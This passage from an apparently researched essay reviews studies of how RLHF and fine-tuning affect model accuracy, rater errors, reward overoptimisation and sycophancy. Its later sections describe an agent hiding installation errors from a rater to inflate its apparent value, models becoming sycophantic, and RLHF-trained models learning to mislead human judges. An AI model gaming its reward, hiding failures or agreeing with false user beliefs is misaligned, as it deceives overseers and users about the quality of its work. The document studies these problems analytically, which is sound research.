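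A month later, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the effect depended on model size. Their small models did much worse on a wide variety of tests after RLHF. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains only the question, and as well as before on few-shot tests, where it also contains a few solved examples. In the larger models, RLHF and a few examples seem to have brought out much the same abilities, as the selection hypothesis predicts.

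The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections to the GPT-4 base model and to the version with RLHF, using prompts with solved examples and explanations. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability to pass exams comes mainly from pretraining. RLHF did, however, noticeably damage the model's calibration.

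Scores on some individual exams changed much more than the averages did. The RLHF model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. Scores rose from 58.3% to 71.7% on the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, and fell from 90.0% to 76.7% on the microeconomics one. Much of this could be chance, because many of the exams are short. On the AMC 12, a 25-question mathematics competition, the score rose from 20% to 32%, a gain of only three right answers.

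RLHF may also have helped on harder material. The RLHF model did better than the base model on 8 of the 11 exams where the base model scored below 70%, but on only 5 of the other 17. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because the exams with the lowest base scores include those where the base model was unlucky, and a second model of equal ability would tend to do better on them.

Multiple-choice exams are also a poor test of whether tuning helps with questions the base model never gets right, since a model that knows nothing will still guess the right option a fifth or a quarter of the time. Exams with written answers would be more informative, but OpenAI considered the base and tuned models' scores on them hard to compare, because its prompts probably favoured the tuned model, which had learned to follow instructions.

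Results on TruthfulQA were very different. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 with RLHF did far better. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained questions from the test, so contamination may explain part of the gain. But InstructGPT had also improved on the test, and selection is a natural explanation for both results. Pretraining text contains both the proverb that you can't teach an old dog new tricks and the fact that old dogs can learn them. A base model predicts likely text, and the proverb is very likely. Human feedback can make the model more likely to state the fact, which most raters know.

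GPT-4 with RLHF got the question about old dogs right, but when OpenAI asked it for the surname of an American rock singer called Elvis whose father was an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins. Far fewer raters would have known the second answer. TruthfulQA largely measures resistance to well-known myths, so a higher score on it is weak evidence of accuracy on obscure facts such as a stranger's birthday.

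### Why base models are hard to test fairly

All these comparisons need a fair score for the base model. *Position*, a November 2025 paper by Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, argues that such a score is hard to get. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, whether or not the text is correct. Even good textbooks include wrong answers to warn students about common mistakes. A base model that sees a question followed by "Answer:" might therefore continue with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. This imitates a textbook well, but scoring software usually reads only the C and records an error.

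Chan and colleagues gave 13 open base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, 7,600 pairs of short arguments to complete. One version reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and it follows that Sam made dinner. In the other version, the second sentence is "Sam made dinner", and nothing follows about Ann's lunch. Most of the models usually completed both versions by picking the name that had appeared only once and repeating the words that had followed it, which produces a valid conclusion in the first version and a fallacy in the second. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that neither the valid conclusions nor the fallacies are evidence that the models were trying to reason. They did not try tuned models on these prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning prevents the fallacy.

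The usual remedy is to put solved examples in the prompt, which show the base model that a correct answer should come next. But the model may pick up only superficial features of the examples, such as their format or how often each option is correct. Base and tuned models have also become less distinct, because many developers now mix questions with correct answers into the pretraining text. Chan and colleagues accept this and agree that a base model's test scores help predict how good it will be after tuning. But they are concerned that an improvement after tuning combines better reasoning with better instruction-following, and that the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

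This problem mostly makes base models look worse than they are, so tuning appears to help more than it does. It strengthens the GPT-4 exam result, because the base model matched the RLHF model despite any such disadvantage. It also means that a higher zero-shot score alone is weaker evidence that tuning taught a model something new.

### Lower accuracy in small open models

When a tuned model scores lower than its base model, an unfair test of the base model is much less likely to explain the difference. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tuned four open models (Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's public dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then continued with either RLHF or DPO. Accuracy on a multiple-choice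 version of TruthfulQA fell in all four models, mostly during the supervised imitation stage.

Li and colleagues report an average decrease of 25% in truthfulness, though they describe it as decreasing "slightly" in a figure caption. The 25% is almost certainly a relative change, since they seem to report other results that way. They give a 31% improvement on an ethics test, where the average error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with RLHF and to 40.3% with DPO. The average improvement was about 17.5 percentage points, which is 31% of the starting value. They also report a 150% increase in stereotypical bias, which can't be in percentage points because the scale only runs from 0 to 100%. A relative fall of 25% in truthfulness would take a model from, say, 32% accuracy to 24%. Guessing among four or five options scores 20 to 25%, so this model would have lost nearly all of its advantage over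 guessing, even though a drop of eight points may seem slight.

The base models repeated one of the options, as the prompt asked, in 92% to 100% of cases. Their few failures would have lowered the scores before tuning and made the fall look smaller, so formatting errors don't explain it.

These results conflict less with OpenAI's than they first appear to. The models are small, and Anthropic's small models also got worse after RLHF. A language model wrote the example answers, and people chose among them for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the training data could easily have contained factual errors. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, but they tested none above 7 billion parameters. Most of the decline came from training the models to imitate example answers, so the study is better evidence about instruction tuning on this kind of data than about learning from comparisons.

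### Training on facts that the model lacks

In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that even correct example answers might make a model less reliable. If a contractor writes an example answer that gives Kalai's real birthday, which the base model never learned, training on it is much like training on an invented date, because nothing the model has learned supports the real one either. After many such examples, the model may come to state facts whether or not it has learned them.

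Gekhman and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They used questions about 12 kinds of facts, such as where a place is or what someone does for a living. To find out what the model already knew, they put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples, and from each prompt collected the most probable answer and 16 random samples. These 170 answers determined the category of the question:

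| Category | How the base model answered | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer was right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer was right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random samples were right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer was right | 36% |

They then tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on facts that were not in the tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Stopping the training early, before it had learned many of them, avoided nearly all of the harm. When training continued for 50 passes through the data, the model learned them all and got worse at the test questions. A simple formula describes its accuracy on the test, in per cent, fairly well:

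accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the tuning set, and U is the same ratio for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, the formula predicts that learning that half will lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The next table shows the percentage of test questions that the model answered correctly when all the tuning examples came from one category.

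| Tuning examples | Training | All questions | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Stopped early | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| Maybe known | Stopped early | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Unknown | Stopped early | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Unknown | 50 passes | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

The last column matches the prediction of the selection hypothesis. No tuning set raised accuracy above 3.2% on questions that the base model never got right. For facts, though, this prediction is easy to satisfy, because the tuning data did not contain the answers to the test questions, and one town's location can't be worked out from another's. The model did learn the unknown facts that were in the tuning data. Tuning can therefore add individual facts, but in this experiment adding them reduced accuracy on others.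 In the bottom row, accuracy on facts that the model had known reliably fell by about 40 points.

Accuracy on the questions in the "maybe known" column was 60.1% after tuning on highly known facts and 69.9% after tuning on other maybe-known facts. Neither training set contained the answers, so tuning on maybe-known facts must have made the model better at using what it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches a model more than style and format, even though most of its knowledge comes from pretraining.

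Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know", in a set where half the examples were unknown. With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all the questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers from 57% to 22%. Further training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers the model gave. They report that Meta took the risk of training on unknown examples into account when it tuned Llama 3, and matched the examples to what the model already knew.

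Gekhman and colleagues used only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the tuning data contained only known facts. The other two models showed the same trends.

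The new study casts doubt on Schulman's explanation. The team invented places and taught the model which countries they were in. Some had lifelike names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If tuning taught a general habit of stating unsupported facts, both kinds should have done about the same harm. But with a million new facts, the lifelike names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by at most 4. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 facts, the harm grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities. New facts apparently interfere with old facts about similar things, so a model that has learned that Bergadena is in Greece may start to say that Milan is there too.

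Interference probably isn't the whole explanation. In the 2024 experiment, the harm also spread to kinds of questions missing from the tuning data, for example from the locations of places to the founders of organisations. The effect there was less than half as large, which suggests that interference between similar facts does matter. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy only on questions that the model had answered reliably before tuning, so they can't tell whether it also became more willing to invent answers to questions it had never been able to answer, such as the one about Kalai's birthday. For hard questions, this willingness to invent answers is the more important part of Schulman's idea.

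The interference is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty, much like the KL penalty in RLHF, for moving away from a lightly tuned copy of the model. This reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. They also tuned the smaller Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. On this ordinary instruction data, the net loss of knowledge was fairly small even without the penalty. Accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below its starting level, though 7.4 points below the highest level that any of the runs reached. With the penalty, it ended 3.1 points above its starting level.

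### Scores after each stage in 2026

Instruction tuning has grown much larger since InstructGPT, which used about 13,000 prompts in its supervised stage. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon tuned GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters. Their supervised stage used 9 million examples, many of them long solutions generated by other models. Chang and colleagues think this stage builds abilities as well as preparing the model for reinforcement learning. With so much material, instruction tuning looks a lot like further pretraining, so the learning hypothesis is more plausible than it was in 2022.

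After the supervised stage, the team used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, first on reasoning problems and then on programming. Four more stages taught the model to follow detailed instructions and use tools, and RLHF came last. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The last two columns give win rates against a reference model on Arena-Hard, which tests the quality of open-ended answers. A dash means the team gives no score for that stage.

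| Model after | GPQA | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage | 68.2 | 90.8 | 90.0 | – | – | – |
| Reasoning stage | 73.5 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 68.6 | – | – |
| Programming stage | – | – | – | 75.9 | – | – |
| Last stage before RLHF | – | – | – | – | 83.1 | 38.6 |
| RLHF (final model) | 75.6 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 53.0 |

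Science scores rose by about 5 points during the reasoning stage, and programming scores rose by about 7 during the programming stage. Mathematics scores were highest right after the supervised stage, but small differences on AIME mean little, since the final model scored 88.3% on AIME 2025 in one evaluation and 90.0% in another.

The table has no row for the base model. Chang and colleagues compared their supervised model with another developer's tuned version of the same base model, so we can't tell from their figures how much the supervised stage added. We also can't tell whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards enabled the model to solve problems it could never solve before, a question researchers still dispute.

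The RLHF stage is easier to interpret because the team measured its side effects. An open reward model scored the answers to about 76,000 prompts from Anthropic's public dataset, which Li and colleagues had also used. Win rates on Arena-Hard rose by 6 points for hard prompts and 14 for creative writing, while the score on AIME 2024 fell from 85.0% to 83.75% and the score on AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0%. As with GPT-4 three years earlier, RLHF barely changed accuracy on difficult questions, although in this case a long series of earlier stages had already trained the model to give correct answers.

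The result depended on the choice of prompts. In a trial with HelpSteer3, a more varied set of prompts, the reward model had difficulty scoring the answers reliably. Its scores rose slowly during training, and the language model got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions.

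## How raters' mistakes become part of the reward

RLHF can favour right answers over wrong ones only as far as raters can tell them apart. A short calculation shows how the incentives change as raters get worse at this.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. Raters approve of right answers at a rate a and of wrong answers at a rate f, which is the false positive rate. If approval earns 1 point and disapproval earns nothing, the average reward for answering is

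p × a + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a hard question correctly (p = 0.2). Raters approve 90% of correct answers (a = 0.9), and they approve 40% of the time when the model declines to answer. If they approve only 10% of wrong answers (f = 0.1), the expected reward for answering is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, which is less than the 0.4 for declining. If they approve 60% of wrong answers (f = 0.6), the expected reward for answering is 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.66, so guessing gets the higher reward even though the model is still wrong four times in five. The two rewards are equal at f = 0.275.

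Under this formula, a small increase in accuracy raises the reward by (a − f) times that increase. A small increase in f, which means making wrong answers more convincing, raises it by (1 − p) times that increase. The table keeps a at 0.9.

| Accuracy (p) | Wrong answers approved (f) | Reward for answering | Gain if p rises by 0.1 | Gain if f rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
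| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

On questions the model usually gets right, improving accuracy raises the reward more than improving persuasiveness does, even when raters are poor judges. In the bottom row, where questions are hard both to answer and to check, improving persuasiveness raises the reward almost three times as much as improving accuracy. Persuasiveness may also be easier to improve. A model that never learned Kalai's birthday can still learn to state a date more confidently, even though more effort won't raise p.

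A model that can estimate its own chance of being right on each question does best by answering whenever

p > (d − f) / (a − f)

where d is the approval rate for declining, and a is larger than f. With d = 0.4 and f = 0.1, it should answer when it is more than 37.5% sure. Once f reaches d, the threshold falls to zero, and the best policy is to answer everything, including questions on which the model has no idea. Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining create a similar incentive.

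The numbers are invented. The calculation treats raters as approving or disapproving of one answer at a time, though they usually compare two. It gives all right answers one chance of approval and all wrong answers another. It also assumes that the reward model copies the raters perfectly, that training finds the policy with the highest reward, and that accuracy and persuasiveness can change independently. The last assumption is doubtful, since a model that learns to reason more carefully may become both more accurate and more convincing. But the main conclusion requires only that raters approve of some wrong answers and that the model can affect which ones.

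### Random and systematic errors

A rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button does much less harm than one who always trusts a confident tone. Suppose raters would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but a fault in the software flips a random 20% of the labels. The data then show A winning

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead in reward shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. A is still ahead, and would be at any flip rate below 50%. In general, if a share ε of the labels flips at random, A's distance from an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Developers need more comparisons to measure the smaller gap, but they can make up for its size by reducing β, the weight of the KL penalty.

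The gap between a and f shrinks by the same factor. In the example where f was 0.1, flipping 20% of the judgements raises the reward for answering from 0.26 to about 0.36 and the reward for declining from 0.40 to 0.44, so declining still earns more.

Now suppose that no labels flip, but 60% of raters prefer a wrong answer because it sounds more certain. The reward model learns to rank the wrong answer higher. Collecting more data doesn't correct this ranking but makes developers more confident in it, because the standard error of the 60% estimate falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons to half a point with 10,000.

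Majority voting doesn't reliably correct these mistakes either. If three raters independently make the wrong choice 60% of the time, their majority is wrong about 65% of the time. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 35% of the time. Coyne suggests that majority labels may be defensible for objective facts, based on an argument by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. But that argument requires each voter to be right more often than not, and raters may not be when a question is hard to check.

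Even raters who contradict themselves may not be making random errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that inconsistent ratings in two datasets were skewed in particular directions. When they left out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters' errors had cancelled out, leaving the raters out should have changed the averages much less. But judging harm depends partly on values, so these figures don't measure how often raters get facts wrong.

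### What raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how an answer's tone affects the errors people catch. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the researchers used hidden instructions to make some answers assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers then looked for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

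| Tone | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Of the three kinds of answer, the assertive ones contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. If every reported error was real, crowdworkers caught about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones, so f would be 0.43, 0.79 and 0.91. It would also mean they never rejected a right answer, so a would be 1, and the incentive for accuracy, a − f, would fall from 0.57 for cautious answers to 0.09 for assertive ones.

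These estimates are rough. The 300 answers covered five writing styles, so each figure rests on at most 60 answers. The people who checked the answers had also designed the experiment. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the gap for assertive answers is so large that small samples are unlikely to explain all of it.

These crowdworkers were also looking for errors, which raters who only choose the better answer may not do. In another part of the study, people scored 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while a separate group marked the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. In terms of the formula, d was low and f was high, although refusing to write a product description is not the same as honestly saying "I don't know". Assertiveness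 correlated with the overall score at 0.68, perhaps partly because better answers also sound more assured. People who were told to look for specific errors before scoring gave scores that reflected those errors more closely.

Raters' preferences may also be weak. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

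In ordinary data collection, nobody swaps the answers, and raters record their choice before any explanation. The participants in this experiment could no longer see the two answers side by side, so some may have forgotten unfamiliar text. The experiment shows that people will defend an answer they rejected a moment earlier, which suggests that many of the original preferences were weak, but it doesn't establish how many were mistaken. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, not much better than chance.

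### From labels to the reward model

Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's public dataset after flipping a random share of the labels. The average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were wrong for one with 2 billion. Under the simple theory, the gap halves at 19% for a preference held by 90% of raters and at nearly 25% for weak preferences, so the smaller model's figure is below the theoretical range and the larger model's is above it.

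Developers could easily miss the damage. They usually check a reward model by how often it picks the answer that raters preferred, and this accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were flipped, because shrinking the gaps between scores leaves most rankings unchanged. The random errors also introduced some bias. Reward models trained on noisier labels gave more weight to length, since superficial features influence the score more when labels carry less information about quality.

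Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in reward nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns. If so, developers should worry about a bias even if it affects only close decisions, such as a preference for the more assertive of two plausible answers.

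Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model instead of human raters. In one version, they added random errors, most often to close pairs, until a third of the labels had changed. The reward models still improved with more data in much the same pattern as without the added errors. Each close pair was still more likely to have the right label than the wrong one, whereas Wu reversed every close pair. The results differ as one would expect if systematic errors do more harm than random ones.

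Reward models add errors of their own. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares many of them on JudgeBench and the correctness part of PPE, which test whether a reward model prefers right answers to wrong ones. Three open reward models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, scored about 60% on PPE and between 58% and 64% on JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%. Developers have better reward models now, but these scores show that reward models of the ChatGPT era were only modestly better than guessing at picking the correct answer when answers were hard to judge.

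A reward model can be a poor guide to correctness even on simple material. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) tested one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped substantially. Some right answers scored lower than wrong answers to the same problem, and the researchers had to discard these pairs before using the rest as a test.

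A learned reward can also be less effective on hard questions. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge model that estimates how likely an answer is to be right without access to the answer key. The judge worked as well as the key as a reward for training on a full set of mathematics problems. On 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, it still improved the model, but less than the key did.

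### Optimising an imperfect reward

Training a reward model can turn raters' chance errors into systematic ones. A rater who misjudges an answer today may judge it correctly tomorrow, but a fixed reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. If it overrates a wrong answer, policy optimisation will keep pushing the language model towards that answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used one of InstructGPT's reward models, with 6 billion parameters, as a "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

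They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

best-of-n: R = d × (α − γ × d)

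reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − γ × log d)

where α and γ are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. Take the best-of-n curve with invented values of α = 1 and γ = 0.25. The gold score is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, returns to 0.75 at d = 3 and is back to zero at d = 4. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues devised the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

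Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the language model from moving too far from its starting point but did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

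Simple random error can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then raises the gold score half as much as the proxy score, because it also selects for lucky noise. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must follow some other pattern, such as being larger among the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

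*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's verdicts instead of the gold score. Correcting for length, a well-known superficial feature, did not eliminate overoptimization.

More comparisons raise the achievable reward, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues proved, in a simplified model, that the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

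√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Past the point where K equals log M, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the gain when data is the limit means multiplying log M by four, which would take a developer from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Their experiments fitted this pattern closely, although a plain logarithm fitted some of them about as well.

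None of these experiments measured whether the answers were true. The gold score stands for what raters would approve, including any errors that would convince them. It falls only when training has gone so far that even the raters would object. Accuracy could stop improving much earlier, while the gold score is still going up.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when it is false, is a well-studied case of rater bias entering the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes it worse. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let g be 1 for answers that endorse the belief and 0 for answers that correct it. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the share of endorsing answers changes by

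Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

where r is the reward, β is again the weight of the KL penalty, and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if endorsing answers tend to have larger values of e^(r/β), and in that case sycophancy increases.

When optimisation is weak, sycophancy increases if answers that endorse a user's mistake have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few endorsing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase sycophancy even if the average favours correction.

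The starting model also matters. With β at 1, a reward lead of 1 took the birthday model from 50% to 73%, but it takes a model that endorses the false belief 1% of the time to only 2.7%. A model therefore has some protection when it firmly knows the answer, but much less when the question is hard. This protection depends on mild optimisation. With β at 0.1, the same lead would take the second model from 1% to more than 99%.

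Shapira and colleagues trace endorsement's higher reward to comparisons between one endorsing answer and one correcting answer. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer, then average over the pairs. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, endorsement has the higher average reward whenever this average is positive. Raters can prefer endorsement in most pairs and still give correction the higher average reward, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for endorsement. For example, if raters favour endorsement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten and correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is 0.365 − 0.460 = −0.095, so correction has the higher average reward.

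Raters might favour answers that endorse a user's misconception because those answers seem kinder, or because the raters share the misconception. The second possibility is more worrying for hard-to-check questions, since those raters would think the answer was accurate.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added wrong hints, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the hint and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, which is a serious error rate even though correcting answers scored higher on most. On the prompts where endorsement scored higher, best-of-n sampling made another model more sycophantic as n increased, while on the rest it made the model less sycophantic.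 That model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty to subtract from the reward for answers that endorse false beliefs, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. They did not train a model with it, and it needs a reliable way to detect such answers. They also think their results support using feedback from rules or other models instead of people. Wu's findings make feedback from models look less promising. When Wu put explicit social pressure on thirteen language models acting as judges, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

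### When raters see only part of what happened

A careful, unbiased rater can also reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. It assumes that raters have a fixed belief about what probably happened given what they can see, and that they compare outcomes by their expected value under that belief. It also assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons, so the problems it describes are not due to a shortage of data.

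In the simplest example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater reads only a log. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, so that the log shows whether it succeeded, or add a command that hides error messages. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts 1 more. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

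| | If CUDA installs | If it fails | True average | Average as the rater judges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal logging | 11 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hiding errors | 11 | −5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The last figure comes from the rater's uncertainty about a log that contains nothing about CUDA. The agent may have hidden a failure, worth −5, or stopped after installing the drivers, worth 1. A rater who considers these equally likely values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 for an admitted failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to earn (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5, and RLHF selects it. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that the omission meant a hidden failure.

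A suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect its 1 point. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Attempting the installation with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, which will probably fail, because it shows that the agent is hiding nothing. The model has a similar reason to avoid saying "I don't know" if raters mistake it for laziness.

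Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation, in which the agent raises its apparent value by making the rater overestimate it more. The second is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less. The researchers proved that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, then an RLHF policy that looks optimal to the rater but isn't must show at least one of these behaviours when compared with a truly optimal policy that the rater would not rank first.

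The reason is simple arithmetic. Average apparent value equals

true value + overestimation − underestimation

If RLHF selects a policy that looks better to raters than the best policy but is actually worse, then raters must overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. The argument holds even if the agent has no intention to deceive, and it also applies to DPO.

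The result depends on raters not fully updating their beliefs as the model's behaviour changes. If a rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, apparent and true values would match on average. In the birthday example, a rater who knew that the model's dates were wrong four times in five would have good reason to distrust a confident date, even if they couldn't check it. But raters usually see answers one at a time and seldom find out afterwards which were right, so they have little chance to learn how often the model is wrong.

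Developers could instead use a training method that accounts for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing what raters believe about the things they can't see. Even with that knowledge, it failed in the example with the 50% chance of success. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so developers can't learn which setting the rater would prefer from any number of comparisons.

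## Whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing

When raters accept many wrong answers, a model can gain more reward by becoming persuasive than by becoming accurate. To test whether this happens, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge two small models' answers before and after RLHF. People approved of more answers after RLHF, but the models' accuracy hardly improved. Other researchers later found faults in the team's code that change what much of the experiment can show.

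### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen and colleagues needed tasks with known answers that people can't check quickly. For reading, they used QuALITY, which has questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Three to five people working without a time limit had settled the right answers. The team kept two options for each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, which has algorithm problems that average 34 tests each. A program counted as right only if it passed every test.

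The team tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 example arguments for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 example programs for the programming task. They then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards.

| Setting | What the reward measured |
|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | A reward model's prediction of which answer users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, would prefer |
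| Reading, task-specific reward | A reward model's prediction of whether evaluators in an earlier study, who had no time limit, would accept the answer and its argument |
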